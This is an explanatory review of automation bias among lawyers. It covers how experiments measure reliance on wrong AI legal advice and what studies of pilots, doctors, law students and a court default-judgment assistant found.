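# Automation bias in legal decision-making: how lawyers handle AI advice, including wrong advice

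## What automation bias is, and why legal work is a special case

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists first described it in airline pilots in the 1990s, and researchers later found it in family doctors, radiologists and students using flight simulators. How it affects legal work is a newer question. An AI system can now give a lawyer a complete case solution, which is a proposed outcome for a legal problem with the reasons for it. The lawyer must then decide whether to adopt that solution.

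Suppose a restaurant chain in the United States orders two hundred ovens and pays a deposit. The manufacturer accepts on a form that adds a clause about storage fees, but never delivers the ovens. The chain's lawyer asks an AI system whether the client can claim damages. Within seconds, the system produces a well-written answer: an acceptance must match the offer exactly, and the manufacturer's reply changed the terms, so it was a counter-offer, no contract was formed, and the client has no claim. Each step follows from the one before, but the first applies the general rule of contract law to a sale of goods. Nearly every state has a separate statute for such sales, under which a definite acceptance normally makes a contract even if it adds terms, so the client probably does have a claim.

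A lawyer who now tells the client to drop the matter makes a commission error, which means doing something wrong because the system advised it. An omission error is missing something because the system did not point it out. The solution doesn't mention the deposit, which the manufacturer would normally have to return even if there was no contract, and a lawyer who works only from the solution may never ask for it.

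Two further terms are over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, as here, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right advice. A lawyer under-relies on a system if it applies the correct statute but the lawyer rejects its answer because of half-remembered lectures about offer and acceptance. Goddard, in a doctoral thesis on software that advises doctors on prescriptions, used the phrase "errors of dismissal" for under-reliance and noted that researchers had studied it far more than over-reliance. Both terms describe behaviour without specifying its cause. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that the word "over-reliance" invites misunderstanding, because people respond to it with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause of the errors.

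### From cockpits to AI advice

The early evidence came from aviation. In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots in a simulated engine fire, with an automated checklist that wrongly told them to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of these pilots complied, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Mosier's group later defined automation bias as the errors of omission and commission people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", that is, when they rely on the cue instead of checking for themselves.

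Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows the effect. Eighty students watched gauges and a map while they kept a simulated aircraft on course. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the other half had none. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed them.

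Blind faith does not easily explain this, because the experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right. The students even underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Over the whole session, students gave more correct responses with the aid than without it (88.67 against 83.68), so an aid can improve average performance and still lead people to make errors they would rarely make alone.

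Doctors also sometimes follow wrong computer advice. In an experiment by Goddard, 26 British general practitioners wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated patients each, first alone and then after seeing computer advice that was wrong in 30% of cases. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, but in 5.2% of all cases a doctor replaced a correct prescription with an incorrect one. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies from healthcare and other fields and found that wrong advice from clinical decision software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

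Automation bias occurs with AI as well as with older software. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next forty were planted wrong advice, meaning incorrect advice that experimenters insert on purpose to see whether participants notice. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced readers were then wrong more often than right. These drops followed a run of flawless advice, and nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, so they don't show the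 error rate of a working clinic.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, lists automation bias among the risks to human autonomy. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. The report adds that the size and duration of the bias seem to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

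All of these systems gave short cues (a warning, a drug, a category), whereas a legal AI system writes pages of argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but acknowledges that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly. The concern is serious for lawyers because they judge each other's work partly by how well ordered the prose is.

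### What it is not

Several neighbouring ideas overlap with automation bias, and studies of lawyers do not always keep them apart.

Complacency is poor monitoring, in which a person who has handed a task to a machine stops watching it closely and notices its failures later, or never. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that it appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias concerns the decision a person makes with the machine's advice, and later reviewers found it even in people who had only one task. This matters for law because a lawyer is typically reading one memo. The two problems overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to misplaced trust and to where people direct their attention.

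Anchoring is the influence of a first proposed answer on a later judgment, whoever proposed it. A trainee's draft on the oven contract would also draw the lawyer towards its conclusion. To test whether advice has a different effect because it comes from a machine, an experimenter has to keep the text the same and vary only the source label, the statement that the advice comes from a machine or from a person. Without that comparison, an experiment in which lawyers follow a wrong AI solution may show only that lawyers follow wrong drafts from any source.

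Some legal writers use the term more loosely. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* (2024) describes automation bias as the tendency to follow computer-generated outcomes over human-generated ones. That is a preference between two advisers, better called algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight because it is said to come from a machine. The opposite is algorithm aversion. The lawyer in the oven case could accept the wrong rule without having a human adviser to prefer or reject.

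Deferring to an expert is often sensible. A general practitioner who accepts a cardiologist's reading of a scan is not biased. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine may also be rational when it reliably outperforms people on something they cannot check in reasonable time. Deference becomes bias when people trust the system more than its reliability warrants and evidence within reach pointed the other way. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the second condition as part of the concept, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing on the instruments contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias.

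### Weak and strong automation bias

Psychologists have long disagreed about why people follow a machine's wrong cues. Skitka's group held that people do so to save effort, and that believing the machine is superior plays only a small part. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed more of the behavior to excessive trust. Jovchevski and colleagues draw on this disagreement to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, while in the strong form, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the system anyway.

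In the oven case, a lawyer who never opens the sales statute shows the weak form. A lawyer shows the strong form by reading the section on acceptance, seeing that it points to a contract, and still sending the client the AI system's conclusion, assuming the system must know something about the case law. Jovchevski and colleagues consider the weak form negligence. They call the strong form epistemic deference, which means treating another's judgment as more authoritative than one's own simply because of its source. They object to it because it undercuts the duty to exercise human judgment where the stakes are high.

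Jovchevski and colleagues' main evidence that people behave in the strong way is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI system. Twenty-nine of those switches improved the result and 38 replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one. A sceptic can reply that an expert who is unsure, and who has seen the system do well, acts reasonably in switching, and Rosbach's team did not control for how sure the experts were. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that the expert's confidence does not matter, because whether trust is well placed depends on how good the system is. That settles the definition, but it means that judging whether an expert's trust was misplaced depends on results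 the expert could not see at the time, and the bad switches only narrowly outnumbered the good ones.

Their other evidence, a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues, is firmer. Players first judged whether a partner would cooperate and then received advice. Among those who thought their partner very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI system encouraged it. Many therefore acted against their own judgment. However, unlike lawyers, the players had no client and no professional duty.

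Some errors fit neither form. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, point to findings of "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people opened the information that would have exposed the wrong advice but made the error anyway. A lawyer may well have the statute on the screen, skim the section for support for the suggested solution, and fail to register the sentence that contradicts it, even though a log of the documents opened would suggest a diligent check.

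### What is peculiar to law

Lawyers now commonly use AI. LexisNexis, which sells legal research and AI tools, surveyed 543 UK legal professionals in mid-2026 for *Scaling up* and reported that 94% used AI. *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) gives the company's earlier figures as 61% a year before and 11% in 2023. Legal research was the most common use, and 52% of respondents worried about becoming too reliant on the technology. LexisNexis has a commercial interest in high numbers, and its 94% includes occasional users. *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022* (Mach, 2026) describes an annual survey of law school alumni in which just over half of the 2022 graduates regularly used AI at work.

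There is much less research on how lawyers handle automated advice than on how pilots and doctors do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the study of decision aids in law as still at an early stage and finds that risk assessment tools have so far had a very modest impact at most. The medical findings may not apply to law, because legal work differs in ways that affect both the bias and how it can be detected.

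The students in Skitka's simulator had gauges that were always right, but lawyers have no equivalent. Many legal problems have several defensible solutions, and the case against an AI system's answer is often another argument, which a competent lawyer might accept or reject. Even the oven case could become arguable if the manufacturer's form said that it accepted only on condition that the buyer agreed to the new clause. Experimenters deal with this by choosing a reference solution, which they treat as correct when they score participants, so their results depend on how sound that choice is. A practising lawyer also faces a risk that the usual definitions of automation bias hardly cover. The lawyer may adopt a tenable AI solution, which is not strictly an error, without considering another that would be better for the client.

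It is also less clear in law which evidence counts as being within reach. Jovchevski and colleagues propose counting information that someone with the expertise the role requires could, with their best effort, recognise as contradicting the system. They exclude information that would take unreasonable effort to obtain, for instance because of workload. The first half of this test is easy to meet in law, because almost every statute and judgment that could contradict an AI solution is in a database a few clicks away. Lawyers will disagree about the second half. Failing to open the sales statute is plainly negligent, but failing to find one unhelpful appeal decision among thousands may only reflect the limit of what a client will pay for.

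Lawyers also get less feedback on their mistakes than pilots do. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine finds out almost at once. The restaurant chain that is told it has no claim will probably believe its lawyer, and the file will close without anyone learning that the advice was wrong. Fabricated citations are a partial exception because a judge or an opponent can look them up, but checking that a statute exists won't show that it was misapplied. People tend to trust a system less when they see it make mistakes, so lawyers who rarely see the mistakes have little reason to adjust their trust.

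Finally, the lawyer is personally answerable. Tony Randle of the law firm Shoosmiths told LexisNexis that mistakes with AI could bring negligence claims, regulatory breaches and court sanctions. That prospect should make lawyers check more, and research on pilots offers some support for this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference, so pilots who were already careful may simply have been more likely to feel accountable.

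Being answerable for a decision can also make people more likely to follow a tool's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk assessment tools particularly reliable at predicting behaviour. They still preferred to use them, because a decision that followed the tool carried less personal and professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues decline to call this automation bias, since it comes from institutional incentives and not from misplaced trust. Counting how often judges follow a wrong score would not distinguish this behaviour from automation bias.

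## How experiments measure reliance on wrong legal advice

If 55 of 100 lawyers adopt a wrong AI solution, the AI may have misled only some of them. Others would have made the same mistake alone or taken the same answer from a colleague. To separate these possibilities, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give every group the same case, and vary the advice each group receives.

### The groups

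To build such an experiment from the oven case, the experimenters write up the facts and choose a reference solution, such as that the restaurant chain probably has a claim under the sales statute. They then draft a wrong solution, W, such as that no contract was formed. They should also give participants access to the statute, because following W counts as automation bias only if participants could have found the evidence against it.

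Some participants form a control group and solve the case without advice. Their answers show how hard the case is. The rest receive either the wrong advice (W) or the reference solution. For each kind of advice, the label names an AI system as the author for half the participants and a colleague for the other half. A full experiment therefore has five groups, including the control group.

The difference between the control group and a group that receives the wrong advice (W) is the total effect of that advice, including the anchoring that any draft would cause. The two groups that receive W read the same words under different source labels, so a difference between them is the effect of the label. Experimenters also need the groups that receive the reference solution, because an experiment with only wrong advice cannot distinguish a careful reader from someone who distrusts every memo and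 would reject correct advice too.

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) did not use legal tasks, but it is a good model for isolating the effect of labeling advice as human or AI. The experimenters told one group that its advice came from a human and the other that it came from an AI algorithm. The advice was identical, and only the stated source and a small icon of a person or a computer differed. The experimenters also told both groups that the source was 80% accurate. Without that information, participants could use the label to judge how accurate the advice was likely to be. A lawyer who believes that AI systems know contract law better than the average colleague, for example, has a reason to give an AI's memo more weight, and the experiment would record that sensible inference as a bias.

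In some legal experiments, the text of the advice varies along with its source. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), 100 laypeople rated how willing they were to act on advice about traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT wrote some of the advice and UK lawyers wrote the rest. Half of the participants knew who had written each piece, so comparing the two halves shows whether knowing the source matters. But nobody read the same text under both labels, so a preference for ChatGPT's advice could come from its content or style.

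Other experiments keep the text the same but do not measure reliance. Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, varied the supposed author of legal documents and asked 75 lawyers and law students to rate their correctness and language, but a lawyer may give a document a low mark and still sign it. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, measured both attitudes and behaviour among 1,019 people with experience in policing or law. Respondents voiced scepticism about algorithms but used their recommendations anyway.

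### A worked example

The figures below are invented. Three groups of 100 lawyers solve the oven case, and every lawyer chooses either W or the reference solution.

| Advice (invented figures) | Choose W | Choose the reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 75 |
| W, labelled as a colleague's | 45 | 55 |
| W, labelled as an AI system's | 55 | 45 |

If 25% of lawyers choose the wrong answer without advice and 55% choose it when an AI recommends it, the advice lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, from 75% to 45%. The 55% figure alone overstates the effect of the advice because it includes lawyers who would have chosen the wrong answer anyway.

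The same memo with a colleague's label raises the share of lawyers choosing W by 20 points, from 25% to 45%. With the machine label, the share is 55%. The machine-specific effect is the 10-point difference between the two labels, and only that difference is evidence that lawyers treat a machine's advice differently. If the firm presented the AI system's memo as a colleague's, 45 lawyers in 100 would still tell the client to drop a good claim.

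The machine-specific part can also be negative, which would indicate algorithm aversion. Its size depends on which human adviser the experimenters choose for comparison. Lawyers might trust an AI system more than a trainee but less than a specialist in sales law. In a study by Kennedy and colleagues, respondents used an algorithm's advice more than an experienced judge's when they forecast reoffending, but relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers when they considered sentences. A finding that lawyers prefer machine advice is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the human adviser used for comparison.

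Small samples make it hard to detect the part of the effect that is specific to machine advice. With 100 lawyers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 30-point effect of advice runs from about 17 to 43 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The interval for the 10-point label effect runs from about −4 to 24 points, which includes zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the experimenters would need about 390 lawyers in each group, and few law firms could supply that many. An experiment with 75 participants that finds no difference between a machine and a human adviser therefore doesn't show that the difference is zero.

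Researchers can collect more data from a small sample by giving each participant several cases, but legal cases take time to read. If a study uses only one or two cases, its result may reflect the peculiarities of those cases.

### Following one person's decision

Comparing groups shows the net number of people the advice moved, but not which individuals changed their minds. The table would look the same whether the wrong memo persuaded 30 lawyers to choose W or persuaded 35 and dissuaded five others. To track individual changes, experimenters ask each participant to decide alone, then show them the advice and ask for a final decision.

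Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two ratios on this procedure. Each covers only cases in which the advice contradicts the participant's first decision:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the number of times people switch to correct advice, divided by the number of cases in which their first decision was wrong and the advice was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the number of times people keep a correct answer against wrong advice, divided by the number of cases in which their first decision was right and the advice was wrong.

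Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 lawyers first decide the oven case alone, with 75 choosing the reference solution and 25 choosing W. All of them then read the AI system's memo in favour of W. If 30 of the 75 switch to W and 45 keep their answer, relative self-reliance is 45/75, or 60%. The ratio excludes the other 25 because they had already chosen W. To measure relative AI reliance, the experimenters give correct advice to a second group of 100 lawyers with the same first answers. If 15 of the 25 who first chose W switch to the reference solution, the ratio is 15/25, also 60%.

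Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases of agreement because nobody can tell whether people who gave the same answer throughout relied on the advice or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same rule. An older scoring method uses only the final answer and would count all 55 lawyers who end with W as over-relying, including the 25 who had chosen it before they saw any advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found the older method in ten and Schemmer's in another ten. Rates of "over-reliance" from different papers may therefore measure different things.

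Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows why the two ratios need to be read together. Online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Among those who saw the advice without explanations, relative self-reliance was 71.87% and relative AI reliance was 29.59%. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the high first figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to wrong advice in about 28% of cases and to right advice in about 30%, which suggests a tendency to keep their first answers more than an ability to tell right advice from wrong. Their accuracy also did not improve, going from 55.50% before the advice to 53.94% after it.

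A drawback of this procedure is that asking for a first decision may make people think harder about the advice that follows. A lawyer who opens an AI draft before reading the file has not made a first decision. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the effect of this order with 150 laypeople who judged a defendant's guilt from witness statements. When the AI assessment was wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing it were accurate, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. The people who had judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could revise their answer, and their accuracy fell to 43.2%. The other group's accuracy at the same step was 34.2%. This difference between the groups was small enough to be chance, so a first decision gave little lasting protection in this experiment.

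In the same experiment, how much automation bias researchers find depends on which answers they count. At that step, 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the machine's wrong assessment outright, 58 gave the accurate answer, and 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, between the two. Counting only the 25 suggests little automation bias, but fewer than half of the participants answered accurately. Lawyers can also choose a middle answer, such as an opinion that the oven contract is "doubtful", which does not adopt W but may still persuade a client to give up.

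Some researchers use two simpler measures, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the advised one. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the advice on a continuous scale, so it suits damages and prison terms. If a lawyer values a claim at $40,000, reads an AI estimate of $100,000 and revises the value to $70,000, the weight of advice is 0.5. Neither measure takes account of whether the advice was right.

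The rate of agreement is an even weaker measure of reliance. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia depart from RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. The officials never record their own judgment before they see the tool's, so that figure could reflect either deference or real agreement.

For lawyers, Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reduces appropriate reliance to two rates: how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Williams, who works at a New York appeal court, points out that omissions are especially hard to catch. Nothing in a memo indicates the authority it leaves out, so a lawyer can find it only by redoing the research. Experiments can measure the effect of an omission because the experimenters know what they removed, and the unassisted control group shows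 how many lawyers would have found it by themselves. If 60 of 100 unaided lawyers mention the restaurant chain's deposit and only 20 of 100 do so after reading a memo that omits it (invented figures again), the memo has lowered the rate by 40 percentage points, even if every statement in it is true.

### Whether the case has a correct answer

All the measures of accuracy depend on the reference solution, so it matters how far lawyers agree when they read identical facts.

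*Vorläufige Ergebnisse der Online-Studie über juristisches Urteilsverhalten* (Engert and Abreß, 2020) reported preliminary results from 642 participants in Germany. Of these, 41% were practising lawyers, 29% legal academics and 4% members of the judiciary. They answered yes or no to questions adapted from real cases. In one, an auditor had approved a company's accounts without obtaining confirmations from its suppliers and so missed that the books were false. Sixty per cent thought the auditor had acted intentionally, a finding that would remove a cap on liability. The Cologne appeal court, on somewhat more complicated facts, had found only gross negligence.

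An experiment that used the court's ruling as its reference solution would mark most unaided participants wrong. An AI memo arguing for intent would count as planted wrong advice, and anyone it persuaded would count as over-relying on AI, even though most of their profession shares that view.

Some of the answers surprised Engert and Abreß. They had expected clear agreement that the seller of a restaurant deceived the buyer by concealing cash wages paid off the books, but only 56% of participants thought so. A question about a rent increase split participants almost in half. When the researchers changed the facts of both cases to obtain clearer majorities, agreement rose to 78% and 87%. They had deliberately chosen questions that precedent did not settle, so these figures overstate how much lawyers disagree about routine matters. Even so, the results show the risk of choosing a reference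 solution by personal conviction. Participants assumed in 74% of their answers that most other lawyers shared their view, and thought they were in the minority in only 12%.

The majority's answer could serve as the reference solution instead. Engert and Abreß mention a classic argument for this, Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, a large enough majority is very probably right if people judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But people may not be more likely to be right than wrong when they lack the information they need.

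In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) gave 41 final-year students, 30 in law and 11 in computer science, the facts of real fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the court had found a violation. The students matched the court about 51% of the time, less than the 60% they would have scored by answering "violation" every time. Law students who had studied the court's work did no better than the computer science students. Mumford and colleagues concluded that the facts alone were not enough and suggested adding references to earlier judgments. If an experiment added wrong AI advice to a task like this, participants would have little basis for resisting it, so following it would reveal little about bias.

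Experimenters can avoid the difficulty by using cases with a clear rule, such as the oven case. Accuracy is then well defined, but errors are also easier to find than in contested cases, so the results may understate how often lawyers go wrong where the law is less settled. The outcome of a case solution can also be right when its reasons are wrong, or vice versa. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension of Schemmer's approach that scores an AI system's answer and its explanation separately, which would suit legal memos. They also note that the usual measures come from tasks with fixed answers, and that researchers have barely explored what should replace them for generative AI.

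Experimenters can measure the influence of advice without a reference solution. In the worked example, the 30-point and 10-point differences compare how many lawyers choose W, so they remain valid even if W is a tenable answer. The experimenters could still conclude that the advice led more lawyers to choose W and that the machine label increased the number further, but they could no longer call those choices errors.

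### Who takes part, and under what conditions

Practising lawyers are expensive and hard to recruit, so researchers often use students or the public instead. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or online workers. Agudo and colleagues defended using laypeople by citing earlier work that found no difference between how laypeople and professionals behave with decision aids in criminal justice. That is plausible for their task, which required people to weigh witness statements, but less plausible for the oven case, because someone who has never heard of the sales statute is unlikely to notice that the memo ignores it.

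Law students have legal training, but they may not decide cases as judges do. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses experiments in which judges and law students decided the same case. The students followed the legal rules more closely, while sympathy influenced the judges even though it was legally irrelevant. The original experimenters concluded that researchers should not use students to study judicial decisions. It is hard to predict how this difference would affect reliance on wrong advice. Students might notice a misapplied rule because they attend closely to rules, but they also have less experience to help them question a confidently worded memo. Inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more than experienced ones did.

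Stakes in these experiments are usually low. Schemmer's participants earned a fixed payment plus 12 cents for each correct answer, whereas a lawyer who gives wrong advice may face a negligence claim. Raees and Papangelis report that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth the effort of finding it, so small rewards could inflate the error rate. Other conditions could lower it, because participants don't face the deadlines and competing work that discourage checking in an office, and they may look for a trick if they know that researchers are watching. A percentage from an experiment is therefore a poor estimate of how often lawyers go wrong at work. Differences between groups are more trustworthy, because everyone in the experiment faces the same conditions.

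Many experiments also prevent participants from looking things up. The students in Mumford's study had no access to precedents and spent about eleven minutes on each case. Lawyers who can search a database can also check advice that way, which helps at least with errors that a search would expose. An experiment without research materials measures whether people can recognise a wrong solution from memory, which is only part of what a lawyer does before relying on advice.

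Participants in a single-session experiment are usually using the AI system for the first time and cannot question it, while a lawyer at work may have used the same product for months and can ask it to defend its answer. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance changes with such experience. Seven of the experiments they reviewed simulated an AI system instead of using a working one. Simulation lets researchers control each mistake, but they must decide how obvious to make it. A memo that cites a repealed statute will mislead fewer lawyers than one that overlooks an exception in a current statute, so this choice can affect the measured rate of over-reliance. Williams found no research on how easy it is to detect the errors of real legal AI tools, so experimenters have no standard for making planted errors realistic.

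## Accepting a wrong solution: what the experiments found

No experiment published in English or German appears to have given practising lawyers or judges deliberately wrong AI advice and compared them with colleagues who had advice from a person or none at all, though one may exist in another language. So nobody appears to have measured how often lawyers adopt a wrong AI solution, or how many of them would have made the same mistake on their own.

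The closest experiments tested law students and laypeople rather than lawyers. The students checked court files with an AI system that made mistakes of its own, and the laypeople judged whether defendants were guilty after a supposed AI system had given them the wrong answer. Studies of doctors and data analysts add some evidence on whether expertise helps people reject wrong advice.

### What is known about practising lawyers

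Some legal writers already treat lawyers' over-reliance on AI as an established danger. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues that generative systems predict likely words instead of reasoning about law, that their fluent, human-like prose encourages lawyers to defer to them, and that the profession should use them with great restraint. The article includes a July 2025 incident in which Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an entire opinion that contained fabricated quotations, misdescribed rulings and a reference to a case that seems never to have existed.

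Incidents like this show that false material can get past trained lawyers and into a ruling. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody counts the drafts that lawyers corrected before filing. Invented quotations are also over-represented, because they are easier to expose than a misapplied rule.

Kennedy and colleagues come closest to measuring what legal professionals do with automated advice. Their respondents, recruited in late 2022, included judges, paralegals and police officers, with lawyers and law students in a single category. The respondents considered forecasts of reoffending and sentences, as well as warrants based on facial recognition. For the warrants, they relied on an algorithm more than on eyewitnesses or anonymous informants. But Kennedy and colleagues set out to measure how much weight people gave to advice from different sources, not whether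 they noticed when it was wrong. Relying on a face-matching algorithm more than on an anonymous informant may be good judgment. The advice was also a short recommendation, with no legal reasoning that a lawyer could check for errors.

*Man and machine* leaves open whether judges systematically distrust AI recommendations or rely on them too much. For the second possibility, it cites two general reviews of automation bias, whose evidence comes largely from medicine and aviation. Claims about lawyers and judges typically rest on evidence from other fields like this. The mechanism is plausible and well documented in those fields, but applying it to the legal profession is an inference.

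### Law students and the Default Assistant

The best evidence from people with legal training concerns default judgments, in which a court rules for the claimant because the defendant never responded. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on cases brought by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases. When they don't, nobody argues their side, so court staff have to check that the claimant has proved the debt. They have about four minutes for a file that averages 55 pages.

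The checks often fail. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue on. Another 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the claimant should have corrected first.

The researchers built an AI system, the Default Assistant, that checks the file against seven legal requirements. For each one, it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", gives a short explanation, and quotes the passages it relied on. For example, it might report that the debtor last paid on December 4, 2022, and quote the sentence of the complaint that gives the date. A reviewer can click through to the page to check that the sentence is there.

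Sixty-six law students took part in a four-hour session. It began with 80 minutes of training, which the researchers had designed with a court attorney who specialises in the kind of case the students would review. The researchers then randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed twelve real cases and had up to ten minutes for each. Both groups used the same website, checklist and case files, but only the group with the assistant saw its recommendations. The reference solution for each case was the majority view of three trained law students who had annotated it beforehand.

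With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to about 94%, and students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. The wrong recommendations were the assistant's own mistakes and were not planted for the experiment. The published accuracy rates allow an estimate of how many there were. The figures below convert those rates into approximate error counts for the 204 case reviews analyzed in each group.

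| Requirement | Assistant wrong | Students wrong without it | Students wrong with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment proved, and claim not too old | 27 | 45 | 24 |
| Balance proved as of the lender's write-off | 12 | 29 | 10 |
| Debtor's address proved | 22 | 31 | 16 |
| Every later owner of the debt identified | 16 | 24 | 14 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Valid sworn declaration | 4 | 6 | 2 |
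| Amount requested matches the complaint | 14 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 103 | 165 | 88 |

The assistant was wrong in roughly 100 of 1,428 recommendations, or about 7%. A student who reviewed twelve cases saw 84 recommendations, about six of them wrong. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the mistakes, so they followed fewer than about 50 of the wrong recommendations.

Even that overstates the harm, since an unaided student would have got some of these points wrong too. To allow for this, the researchers checked how the unaided group did on the same points. Where the assistant was wrong, students who saw its recommendation did slightly worse than those who did not. The difference was only a few cases for each requirement, but it appeared across requirements, and the researchers concluded that over-reliance is hard to eliminate.

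The assistant prevented many more errors than its wrong recommendations caused, and students who used it made about 77 fewer errors overall. They made 62% fewer errors about the written-off balance and 47% fewer about the date of last payment. Both tasks involve searching many pages for one fact, which takes a person a long time, but the fact is quick to verify once someone has found the passage.

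Some students also rejected correct advice. Each requirement has only two answers, so a student with the assistant could make an error only by following a wrong recommendation or overriding a correct one. If fewer than about 50 of the 88 errors came from following wrong recommendations, then probably 30 or more came from overriding correct ones. A few of those may have occurred because students ran out of time, since the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Even so, under-reliance seems to have caused many of the remaining errors, although the experiment's designers were mainly worried about over-reliance.

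Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how often defective requests get through, which is the failure that matters most to a debtor. The numbers here are small. The assistant helped most with requests for more money than the complaint had claimed: students without it caught 11 of 18, and students with it caught 17. Students with the assistant also rejected slightly more requests that were in order. For defects in the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught 12 of 19, and those without it caught 13. Both groups caught only three of the six cases in which the claimant had not properly shown who had owned the debt. Worledge and colleagues describe this requirement as taking substantial additional reasoning, so it is the closest to ordinary legal analysis, but six cases are too few to show whether the assistant helps with it.

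The experiment made the assistant's mistakes unusually easy to catch. The students had just completed training in the exact task, and they had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff have. Each recommendation also came with its evidence. In the oven case, a quotation would offer less protection, because the AI memo could quote the rule on offer and acceptance accurately but be wrong to apply it to a sale of goods. A lawyer who clicked on the citation would confirm only that the quotation was accurate.

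The reference solution also leaves some doubt about what counted as a mistake. Two annotators working separately agreed 88% of the time on the date of last payment, the requirement on which the assistant "erred" most often. The third opinion made the reference more reliable, but a student who followed a supposedly wrong recommendation on a disputed point may have read the file reasonably. Each student reviewed twelve cases, so the 204 reviews in each group came from far fewer people, and a few very careful or very trusting students could have shifted the results.

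Court attorneys could do better or worse than the students. They often have months of experience and feedback from judges, which should help them recognise an odd recommendation. But they would also use the assistant every day, and Worledge and colleagues warn that weeks or months of use could produce over-reliance or under-reliance that a single session can't reveal. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court. The students' assistant was built on GPT-4.1, an older model. A current system would probably make fewer errors, but reviewers would then have fewer chances to learn that it can be wrong.

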